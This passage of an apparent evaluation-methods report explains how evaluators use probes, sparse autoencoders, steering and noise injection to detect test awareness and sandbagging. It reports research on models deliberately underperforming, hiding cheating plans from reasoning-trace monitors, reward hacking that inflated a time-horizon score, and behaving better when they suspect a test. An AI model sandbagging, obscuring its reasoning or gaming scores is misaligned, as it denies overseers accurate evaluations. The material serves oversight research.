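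*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but also separates reading a model's internals from writing to them. The report, which Google supported, draws on 39 experts. It rates write access as the riskiest kind because someone could tamper with the model's behaviour, whereas read access mainly creates a risk of theft. The recommended protections include secure enclaves (protected hardware on which the model runs), environments that block the export of data, logins that expire automatically, and interfaces limited to the agreed task. Tampering should matter much less if evaluators write only to a temporary copy that the developer then deletes.

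The interface can return very little data. Suppose an evaluator wants to score 500 prompts at one layer, where each activation has 5,000 numbers. Returning the activations would reveal 2.5 million numbers. If the evaluator instead uploads the scoring formula, the server returns only 500 scores. But the evaluator must then trust the developer to run the right model and return the true results. Repeating a random sample of the work on site would be a reasonable check.

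### Reading what the model contains

The easiest method is to read the reasoning trace. Evaluators need the raw trace, because a summary may omit a relevant remark. They label each run, usually with another model's help, and count the labels. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had an AI judge score each response from 0 (no sign that the model suspects a test) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour strategically), and told it to choose the lower score when unsure. Reading the trace misses anything the model doesn't write down.

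A **linear probe** looks for one property in the activations. It is a simple classifier with the formula:

probability = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The product *w*·*h* is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) then turns *w*·*h* + *b* into a probability. Suppose that *h* has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and that training has produced *w* = (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* = 0.3. Then *w*·*h* + *b* = 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the probability is about 69%.

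To train the probe, evaluators record activations for prompts with known labels, such as "test" and "ordinary use", and choose the *w* and *b* that best predict the labels. A quicker way is to average the activations for each label and use the difference between the two averages as *w*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, recommends the simplest probe that works, because a complicated one may compute the property itself from other information in the activation.

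A probe can find only what someone thought to label. A **sparse autoencoder** needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as *h*, and each *z* is how strongly that feature is active. There are usually many more features than numbers in *h*, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. In the standard version, training minimises

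‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

For one token in the insider test, the output might be "exam question" at 3.1, "computer network" at 1.4 and "password" at 0.6, with every other feature at zero. People or other models choose these names after looking at the texts that activate each feature most, so a name is a hypothesis about the feature. The features do not explain the difference between *h* and *ĥ*. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for some open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For a closed model, the developer has to provide an autoencoder or give the evaluators enough activations to train their own.

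Other tools put activations into words. The oldest, the **logit lens**, takes the matrix *U* that the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each possible next word, and applies it to an earlier layer:

word scores = *Uh*

The output ranks the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. Earlier layers may store information in a different form, so the ranking can be misleading. The **Jacobian lens** first multiplies *h* by a matrix *J*, which records how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many prompts. It is meant to show what the activation makes the model more likely to write, including later in the text. Barez and colleagues report that it is most informative in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

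These lenses can help separate recall from reasoning. For example, a model might be asked, "What is the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo?" If "Norway" ranks high in the middle layers and "krone" only later, the model probably worked out the answer in two steps. If "krone" appears without "Norway", recall is more likely, although the lens may have missed the first step. A simpler check uses the probabilities of output words, which are available at AL2. A model that has memorised a published solution may give its exact wording a much higher probability than an equally good rewording.

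Two further tools describe activations in whole sentences. With **Patchscopes**, the evaluator takes an activation from the test and inserts it at a placeholder in a second prompt, which asks the model to repeat or describe what is there. With **LatentQA**, the evaluator trains a copy of the model on activations paired with questions and answers about them, then asks it about new activations, such as "Does the assistant believe this is a test?" Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders, another tool of this kind, to look for test awareness that a model doesn't write down. Because the answers are so readable, evaluators can easily trust them too much, but the model that puts the activations into words may have worked out the original prompt and guessed the rest.

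### Testing whether the model uses it

An activation can contain information that has no effect on the model's output. All the methods above can show that information is present, but to find out whether the model uses it, evaluators need to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

**Attribution** comes close to this without making the change. It estimates how much each input word or internal component contributed to an output. A common estimate is:

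contribution ≈ *g*·(*h* − *h*₀)

Here *h*₀ is the activation on a comparison prompt and *g* is the gradient of the output being studied, such as the score for the word "yes". Evaluators get a ranked list of the words or components that seem to matter most. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation, which may be false for large changes. Barez and colleagues note that attribution methods can disagree and can highlight inputs that the model is insensitive to. The ranking is therefore best used to decide what to test next.

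Attribution can also trace an output back to training data. OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that match the output word for word. Such matches are direct evidence about recall, but to find them evaluators need search access to the data, which Charnock and colleagues include only at AL3.

**Activation patching** directly tests the effects that attribution estimates. The evaluator runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second and checks whether the output changes. In the Oslo example, the evaluator could take the part of the activation that represents the country in a question about Tokyo and copy it into the run on the Oslo question. If the answer changes from "krone" to "yen", the model was using the intermediate step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have recalled it directly, or it may have stored the country in a second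 place that the evaluator didn't change.

**Steering** adds a chosen direction *v* to the activations while the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The direction can be a probe's weights, the difference between two averages or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes the other way. Evaluators try several strengths and record how the model's behaviour changes. They can also remove a direction altogether. If *v* has length 1, the formula is:

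*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

If adding a "this is a test" direction to a model's activations makes it hold back, that direction is enough to cause the behaviour. If removing the direction makes the model stop holding back, the behaviour depended on it. If removal has no effect, the model may still represent the same information elsewhere.

Evaluators can also delete a remark such as "this looks like a test" from the reasoning trace and let the model continue from there. Apollo Research reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved worse after researchers removed such remarks. This method requires permission to edit the trace, which read access doesn't include.

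A cruder intervention is to add random noise to the model's weights:

*θ*′ = *θ* + *ε*

Here *θ* stands for the weights and *ε* for random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Random changes to the weights normally lower a model's score, so a rise suggests that something was holding the score down. This method requires no labels and no theory about where the suppression happens, but it can't show what was being suppressed or why.

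Nobody knows the right amount of noise in advance. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tries values of *s* from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five random draws for each, or about 500 runs in total. With that many runs, the best score can be high by chance. Suppose a model guesses the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions, and the noise makes its guesses independent from run to run. It would average 50%, but its best run out of 500 would score about 61%. Evaluators should therefore choose the noise level using half of the questions and report the score on the other half.

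### A worked example: a probe for "this is a test"

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model recognises that the network in the insider test is simulated, and whether this lowers its score. The procedure below builds on the one used by Heidari and colleagues, but the results are invented.

The evaluators start with pairs of prompts that differ only in how they describe the situation. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs, telling the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Sixteen pairs with one wording may not be enough. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six descriptions of a test with six of ordinary use to make 36 probes, and found that the choice of wording could reverse a conclusion about which models were more aware of being tested. The evaluators therefore use several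 wordings of each kind and report the result for each.

They record the activation at the last token of each prompt, average the activations for each label and subtract:

*v* = average *h* on "test" prompts − average *h* on "ordinary use" prompts

They then scale *v* to length 1. A new prompt's score is *v*·*h*, and a higher score means the prompt is more test-like. The score can be based on the last token alone, but *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) scores every token and takes the average, which may catch a signal that has faded by the end of the prompt.

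The evaluators repeat this at every layer. They then use a separate set of labelled prompts to choose the best layer, fit the two numbers that turn the score into a probability, and set the cut-off above which they count a prompt as recognised. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses the cut-off that maximises Youden's *J*, the share of test prompts flagged minus the share of ordinary prompts flagged. A cut-off that flags 80% of the test prompts and 10% of the ordinary ones has a *J* of 0.7.

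Next, they check the probe on formats it hasn't seen. Tests often look like exam questions and ordinary requests often look like chat, so a probe may have learned to detect the format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, use prompts that combine both formats with both situations. Two probes might give these average probabilities of "test":

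| Prompt | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam format, test | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Exam format, ordinary use | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Casual format, test | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Casual format, ordinary use | 0.20 | 0.15 |

An evaluator who compared only exam-style tests with casual requests would see a gap of 0.70 for both probes. The full table shows that changing the situation moves probe A by only 0.10, while changing the format moves it by 0.60. Probe B has the opposite pattern, so the evaluators keep it.

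The evaluators then compare the probe with controls. The usual measure is **AUROC**, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose probe B has an AUROC of 0.84. In a control task, the evaluators shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which gives 0.58. They also classify the prompts by length alone, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) does, and get 0.68. Probe B beats the better control by 0.16, about half its 0.34 margin over guessing. The control probe's score must also come from its best layer, because the best of 80 layers can look good by chance.

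So far, the evaluators have evidence that the model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. To see whether this affects performance, they steer along *v* during the insider test. Heidari and colleagues scale the added vector to the average size of the model's activations, so that a strength of 0.4 adds a vector 40% as long as a typical activation. They measured only how far the model's text showed awareness of a test, so evaluators interested in capability need to record the task score too. With 200 runs in each condition, the results might be:

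| Steering | Mentions a test | Reaches the pump controls | Unrelated questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 20% | 81% |
| Towards "ordinary use" | 3% | 34% | 80% |
| Towards "test" | 41% | 11% | 80% |
| Random direction of the same length | 12% | 19% | 80% |

Steering towards "ordinary use" raises the success rate from 20% to 34%, an increase of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 23). The random direction has little effect, and the model's answers to unrelated questions show that the steering hasn't damaged it in general. These results suggest that the model performs worse when it recognises a test. The evaluators should now treat 34% as their best estimate of what it can do, though this is still a lower bound.

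If the mentions changed but the success rate didn't, recognition probably wasn't lowering the score. If the random direction changed the success rate as much as *v* did, the effect wouldn't be specific to *v*. If nothing changed, *v* might be the wrong direction or *α* too small. Raising *α* has limits, since Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made one model return empty responses.

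Evaluators should also steer along related directions, such as one for trying to please the user. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that features linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as features linked to scheming. So a result like the one in the table could come from something broader than recognising a test.

An evaluator with only AL1 can try a rough version by adding a sentence to the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that this changed the studied model's behaviour more than steering its activations did. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation worked much better than telling it that it was in deployment, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. But a model may disbelieve such a sentence, or treat it as further evidence that it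 is being tested.

### Choosing a method

Evaluators can start with the reading methods, which usually take fewer resources, and save interventions for cases where the result could change how they interpret the score. AL3 in the table includes a narrower arrangement in which the developer runs the method on its own servers.

| Question | Ways to look for evidence | Ways to test whether it matters | Access |
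|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model recognise the test? | Read the trace; train a probe for "this is a test" | Change the prompt; edit the trace; steer along the probe's direction | AL1 for reading the trace and changing the prompt; special permission for editing the trace; AL3 for the rest |
| Did it recall the answer or work it out? | Compare the probabilities of the published wording and a rewording; search the training data; look for intermediate steps with a lens | Patch in a different intermediate step and see whether the answer follows | AL2 for word probabilities; AL3 for the rest |
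| Does it hold knowledge it didn't use? | Train a probe for the fact; ask a tool that puts activations into words | Strengthen the fact's direction and see whether the model acts on it | AL3 |
| Was it suppressing a response? | Read the trace; look for active features linked to refusal or deception | Remove the suspected direction; add noise to a temporary copy of the weights | AL1 for the trace; AL3 for the rest |
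| Was something else affecting the result? | Compare sparse-autoencoder features in successful and failed runs; use attribution to rank them | Add or remove the highest-ranked features one at a time | AL3 |

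## How far partial internal evidence can be trusted

Inspecting a model's internals takes time and access that outside evaluators rarely get, so they need to learn something from it that they couldn't learn from the model's behaviour. Researchers test this by planting a hidden rule or ability in a model and checking whether inspection helps someone find it. In these tests, several popular tools found real patterns inside the model that were unrelated to what had been planted.

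### Predicting a model's decisions

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case has ten fields, and a rule uses one to four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might be to answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

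A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong fields. This design matters because an evaluator can often ask a model for its rule. If the model gives an honest explanation, a tool that seems to reveal the rule may add nothing to it.

For each model, GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from ten cases and the model's decisions in them. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. In some conditions, GPT-5.1 also received the model's explanation or the output of one inspection tool. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

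| Added to the ten cases | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model says when asked why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (attribution) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients (attribution) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing (mapping how features influence one another) | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
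| Nothing, but a program searches for rules that fit | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked better than any tool. When they were absent or misleading, the two attribution methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. None of the other tools clearly beat using no tool.

In the last row, a program with no internal access did almost as well as relevance patching by searching for decision rules that fitted the ten cases, which makes even the successful methods look less impressive. The program was given the form of the rules, an advantage that an evaluator of a real model wouldn't have. Still, evaluators considering an expensive inspection should first check whether they have made full use of the behavioural data.

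Relevance patching was much better at showing which fields mattered. For models with no explanation, it raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, with penalties for both missed and wrongly named fields. Accuracy rose less because GPT-5.1 still had to work out the thresholds. Internal evidence helped more when behavioural evidence was scarce. With three cases instead of ten, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points for models whose explanations were absent or misleading.

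Zhong and colleagues then examined why most of the tools failed. They scored each field's importance with each method and measured why the scores varied. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation came from whether the rule used the field. For the logit lens, 47% came from which field it was, and only about 2% from whether the rule used it. A model that reads about a red car represents the colour even if colour has no effect on its decision, and the logit lens detects that representation. Attribution methods such as relevance patching work backwards from the decision, so they are more likely to find what the model used.

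They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

Here *I* is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond the known cases and the explanation. If the output only repeats what the evaluator already knows, *I* is zero and the tool can't help. Otherwise the limit is loose, since even 0.005 nats allows a gain of up to 5 points. Evaluators can estimate the real gain by giving two analysts the same transcripts and the same amount of time, but giving only one of them the tool.

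Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that do poorly on simple rules in a small model are unlikely to succeed in real audits. That seems reasonable for most of the tools, but less so for sparse autoencoders, because the ones tested came from earlier work on Gemma 2 and may have had no feature for a rule planted later. Simple improvements seem unlikely to change the results much, since an AI research agent tried 78 variations over about 25 hours and its best one beat relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points.

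### Finding the models that sandbag

Pando tests whether inspecting a model's internals helps to predict its decisions. Taylor and colleagues at the AI Security Institute ran an auditing game that is closer to what a capability evaluator needs, because one team had to work out which of five models another team had trained to underperform.

Two of the five models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did so on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak did so only on hacking challenges. The three honest models were chosen to cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was the 8B model with extra layers that did nothing.

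The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one model correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit for deployment. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time they correctly flagged Cedar and cleared Maple, but they wrongly cleared Oak, which they had flagged before.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
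|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious | Found repeated tool errors, which an honest model might also make | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Smaller gains than for some honest models | An 8-point gain on hacking challenges | Gains even from irrelevant text |
| Probes for deception | High scores on many tasks | Failed | Double negatives set off Baobab's probe |
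| Training on one correct demonstration | Restored full performance | A gain of about 35 points, measured only after the game | Gains of about 10 points on some tasks, and more at noughts and crosses |
| Training on a different task | Large gains on most tasks | Almost no effect | Some gains |
| Sparse autoencoders, after the game | Features for errors, hedging and refusal | Similar features | A refusal feature was also prominent in the original Llama |

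The investigators suspected Yew partly because it repeated commands that had already failed. But Yew was the same 8B model they were using as a trusted reference, with extra layers added. They had expected Yew to be more capable, so they mistook ordinary incompetence for deceit. Evaluators can easily make this mistake with a large new model that does worse than its size suggests.

The probes gave the best evidence in the first phase, but the investigators didn't rely on them because they couldn't tell whether a high score meant deception, even after checking the probes on other data. The internal evidence about Cedar was right, but it didn't change the verdict. Taylor and colleagues say that looking more closely at which words set off the probes might have given the investigators more confidence, but probably not certainty.

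Training on a demonstration worked best, but it can exaggerate how much ability a model was hiding. It raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the trigger that the researchers had built in to restore Oak's hidden ability raised it by only 13.

Two sandbagging models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate how often any method works. The game was harder than most real cases in one way, because the researchers had trained the models to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that decides to sandbag by itself may leave more evidence in its reasoning trace. The game was easier in another way, because its rules banned training the models to evade internal methods.

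### Restoring an ability from the inside

Noise injection seemed at first to solve two separate problems, detecting sandbagging and removing it. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* divides a model's best score with noise in its weights by its score without noise. The average ratio on each test was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it wasn't trained on.

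Most of these models were sandbagging because the prompt told them to answer incorrectly. In a more realistic case, Mistral Large was told to do its best but then read a developer's note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Its ratio was about 1.5, compared with 1.1 when the note said the opposite.

The method worked much less well a year later. Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak after the auditing game and found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't. The difference was statistically significant but far too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. This may be partly because the ratio depends on the starting score. A model that goes from 5% to 50% has a ratio of 10, while one that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.2. Oak was hiding only 13 points, so even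 a perfect method would have produced a modest ratio.

Targeted changes can work better than random noise, at least when researchers know what they are looking for. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They propose that early layers record whether to underperform along one direction in the activations, and that a later layer reads this record and settles on an answer. Changing the record between those two points should restore the ability. If *v* is the direction, with length 1, and *t* is the average value of *h*·*v* when the model answers honestly, the change is:

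*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *h*·*v*)*v*

This change worked in 28 of 33 runs, across models that were sandbagging because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The median run recovered 96% of the hidden performance. The change failed when it was made too early, because later layers could record the instruction again, and when it was made too late, because the model had already chosen its answer.

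The simpler method failed at every layer on models trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal state across many layers. Replaying the internal record of a password at every layer restored those models, and the exact wording of the password mattered surprisingly little. But Tan and colleagues tested this only on password-locked models, so it may not help with a model that sandbags for another reason. To calculate *v* and *t*, the simpler method also needs examples of the same model answering honestly. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging usually doesn't have these, and getting them would solve most of the problem. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how sandbagging can work than of whether an evaluator could find it in an unfamiliar model.

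### How much to believe an alarm

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when sandbagging is rare. If sandbagging occurs in 1% of 10,000 runs, a detector that catches 80% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce 80 correct flags and 495 false ones.

| | Sandbagging | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
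| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are right, or about 14%. In general, if *p* is the share of runs with sandbagging, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest runs that it flags:

share of alarms that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Catching more of the sandbagging barely makes the alarms more reliable. With a 5% false-alarm rate, even a detector that caught all of it would be right in only 17% of its alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would make 45% of the alarms right, and reducing it to about 0.8% would make half of them right.

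The detector can still be useful. Evaluators could find up to 80% of the cases by reading the 575 flagged transcripts instead of all 10,000. Of the flagged transcripts, 14% are real cases, which is plenty for deciding which tasks to repeat with better elicitation but much too low for telling the public that a model deceived its evaluators.

Other evidence can make an alarm more convincing. If a model's score has already dropped when the prompt mentions a test, an evaluator might put the chance of sandbagging at 10%. The same alarm would then be right 64% of the time. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged a run from the original 10,000, the two would be right 72% of the time, provided that their errors were independent. The errors of two deception probes would probably not be independent, because Baobab's double negatives might set off both. A probe and a fine-tuning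 test are more likely to fail for different reasons.

All these figures apply only if evaluators know the false-alarm rate, which can vary a lot between models. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found that probes trained by comparison with an original model flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned versions, because the probes had learned to recognise fine-tuning. The choice of comparison data caused a similar problem in the auditing game, where Maple's probe scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations but not with a larger, more varied set.

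Smaller errors also matter when evaluators estimate how often a model sandbags. With the detector above, they would subtract the 5% false-alarm rate from the share of runs flagged and divide by 0.75, the difference between 80% and 5%. If the false-alarm rate were actually 6%, a model that never sandbagged would appear to do so in 1.3% of runs. Evaluators who can't measure the false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point can't distinguish rare sandbagging from none.

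### What a clean reasoning trace is worth

Evaluators are most likely to have access to the reasoning trace. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors that read the trace outperform those that see only the model's actions, and that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. But training can teach a model to leave out of the trace the information evaluators want to see.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its plans and kept cheating. Anyone who relied on the reasoning trace would have thought the model's behaviour had improved much more than it had. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on a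 model's written reasoning. Evaluators should ask developers whether any part of training penalised the reasoning, even by accident, before treating a clean trace as reassuring.

A model can also leave something out because it doesn't need to write it down. The AI Security Institute measured how difficult a mathematics problem could be before models needed written working to solve it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Deciding to get a multiple-choice question wrong probably takes much less reasoning than solving such problems.

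Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated their poor control as a safeguard. By December, the institute had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

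OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects both trends to how developers build models. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over the trace. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through the trace to get harder as models become more capable.

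The AI Security Institute (AISI) has become more pessimistic about oversight over the year. In May, it said that existing methods largely worked well, but identified more than twenty ways in which they could deteriorate. One risk was that people might no longer be able to interpret models' internal representations, which would affect probes and sparse autoencoders as well as traces. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. People can judge this from actions, outputs and any other available evidence, so a trace is only part of what an evaluator should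 examine. According to the primer, many monitoring techniques are also new and their limits are poorly understood.

A trace in which a model plans to fail a test is still strong evidence of sandbagging, but the absence of such a plan from a trace has become weaker evidence of honesty. This affects how to read Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, in which about half the traces showed no clear sign that the model suspected a test.

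### Suppressing test awareness before a release

One way to deal with silent awareness is to suppress it and observe the model's behaviour. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised alignment tests and behaved unusually well when it did. According to the model's system card, researchers inhibited internal representations linked to test awareness. Misbehaviour then increased in some tests, but generally not above the level of earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that test awareness had not seriously undermined its assessment.

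This finding about propensity made Anthropic's estimate of the model's conduct somewhat less favourable and more credible. It did not change any capability verdict, because the company tested for dangerous capabilities separately. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested could change such a verdict if evaluators did it during a capability test and the score crossed the threshold. In the invented insider example, steering the model towards "ordinary use" raised its success rate from 20% to 34%, which would have changed the verdict if the threshold were 30%.

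### False confidence and hidden abilities

Barez and colleagues argue for looking inside models because standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They also warn that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of a model's internals may fail unexpectedly.

Cedar supports the first concern, because it imitated a weaker model so well that its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. If a strong model's answers had exactly the same pattern as a weak model's, nobody could tell the two apart by reading them. But this argument applies only when evaluators observe the model as it is. They can also train it and test it again, which exposed Cedar without anyone interpreting its activations. So behaviour can expose a hidden ability if evaluators can train the model on a correct example.

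Internal evidence is most valuable when evaluators have no correct answer to train on and the model may be resisting reinforcement learning, because they then have few alternatives to probes and steering.

False confidence comes mainly from reassuring results. If an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and a probe with the error rates above doesn't flag it, that chance falls to 2.3%. But if the model sandbags in an unfamiliar way that the probe catches only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.6%. Evaluators can measure the catch rate only on examples of sandbagging they already have, most of which researchers created. Oak shows how badly a probe can do on a different kind of sandbagging. An evaluator who reports the 2.3% figure is therefore assuming that real sandbagging resembles the examples used to test the probe.

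An intervention that raises a model's score carries much less of this risk. If a model completes a task after steering, that is evidence that it has the capability, even if the evaluators are wrong about what the steering did. They only need to check that the intervention didn't supply part of the solution and that the improvement holds up on new tasks.

Evaluators can therefore raise their estimate of what a model can do on internal evidence more readily than they lower it. A suspicious probe result is a reason to run more tests, and a higher score after an intervention should replace the old one. A probe that finds nothing should count for little unless evaluators have shown that it catches several kinds of sandbagging in the same model, including some that its designers didn't know about in advance. When time is short and a correct demonstration is available, fine-tuning on it is probably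 a better first step than a detailed study of the model's features.

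## Checking, reporting and acting on the result

Evaluators should read what a model did before they trust its score. In the insider test, a model might appear to reach the pump controls in 26 of 200 attempts. Some of those successes may come from a password that an earlier run left in a file, and some of the failures may come from a simulated machine that never started.

### Checks to run before believing a score

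OpenAI asks evaluators to look for reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut), refusals, contamination (the model has seen the answers or can look them up), broken tasks and sandbagging. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) also covers faulty grading, tuning on the test tasks and badly configured copies of a model. NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published this guidance for outside evaluators in July.

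| Problem | Usual effect on the score | How to look for it | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | Search transcripts by keyword and with another model, then have people read the suspicious runs | Close the shortcut and repeat the attempt |
| Contamination | Too high | Compare public tasks with private ones; see whether the model recites details of a task before solving it | Rely on the private tasks |
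| Tuning on the test | Too high | Ask which tasks the evaluators used while adjusting prompts and settings | Report results only on other tasks |
| Broken tasks | Usually too low | Have a person or a script solve every task | Repair or remove them for all models |
| Refusals | Too low | Count them, including evasive answers | Repeat with a version that doesn't refuse |
| Grading errors | Either | Have people grade a random sample | Correct the score |
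| A degraded copy of the model | Too low | Compare a few results with published ones | Fix the settings or change the provider |

Sandbagging rarely shows in a transcript, so it needs experiments such as training the model on a correct demonstration.

Evaluators should check all the tasks for faults, not just the ones the model failed. If they check only the failures, they will fix the faults that lowered the score and miss the ones that raised it, such as an answer left in the task's files.

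Establishing contamination requires a comparison. Suppose a model solves 80% of 200 public tasks but only 62% of 50 private ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 3 to 33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the private tasks may be harder. If an older model, trained before the public tasks came out, does equally well on both sets, contamination is the better explanation.

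To avoid tuning on the test tasks, NAAIMES suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the full set and reporting results on the remaining 20–30%. With 50 tasks, that leaves only 10 to 15 for the result. Holding tasks back matters most when estimating a success rate. A model that breaks into a network after weeks of prompt adjustments has still shown that it can do so, provided that the prompt didn't contain the route.

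Graders also need checking when they are language models. Suppose an AI judge passes 30% of 1,000 answers. People then grade a random 100 of them and pass 25, while the judge passed 31 of the same 100. One correction that NAAIMES mentions, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between the human and AI grades to the judge's overall rate:

corrected rate = 30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%

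If the judge and the human graders disagreed on ten answers, the margin of error is about 7 points. With the 100 human grades alone, it would be 8.5 points, so the judge adds some precision but can't replace the human graders.

### METR's correction for GPT-5.4

Reward hacking can account for about half of a headline result. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers found some successes came from reward hacking, and that disqualifying them cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

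A **time horizon** measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, using the time they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and security, and times most of the tasks this way. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has this form:

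chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

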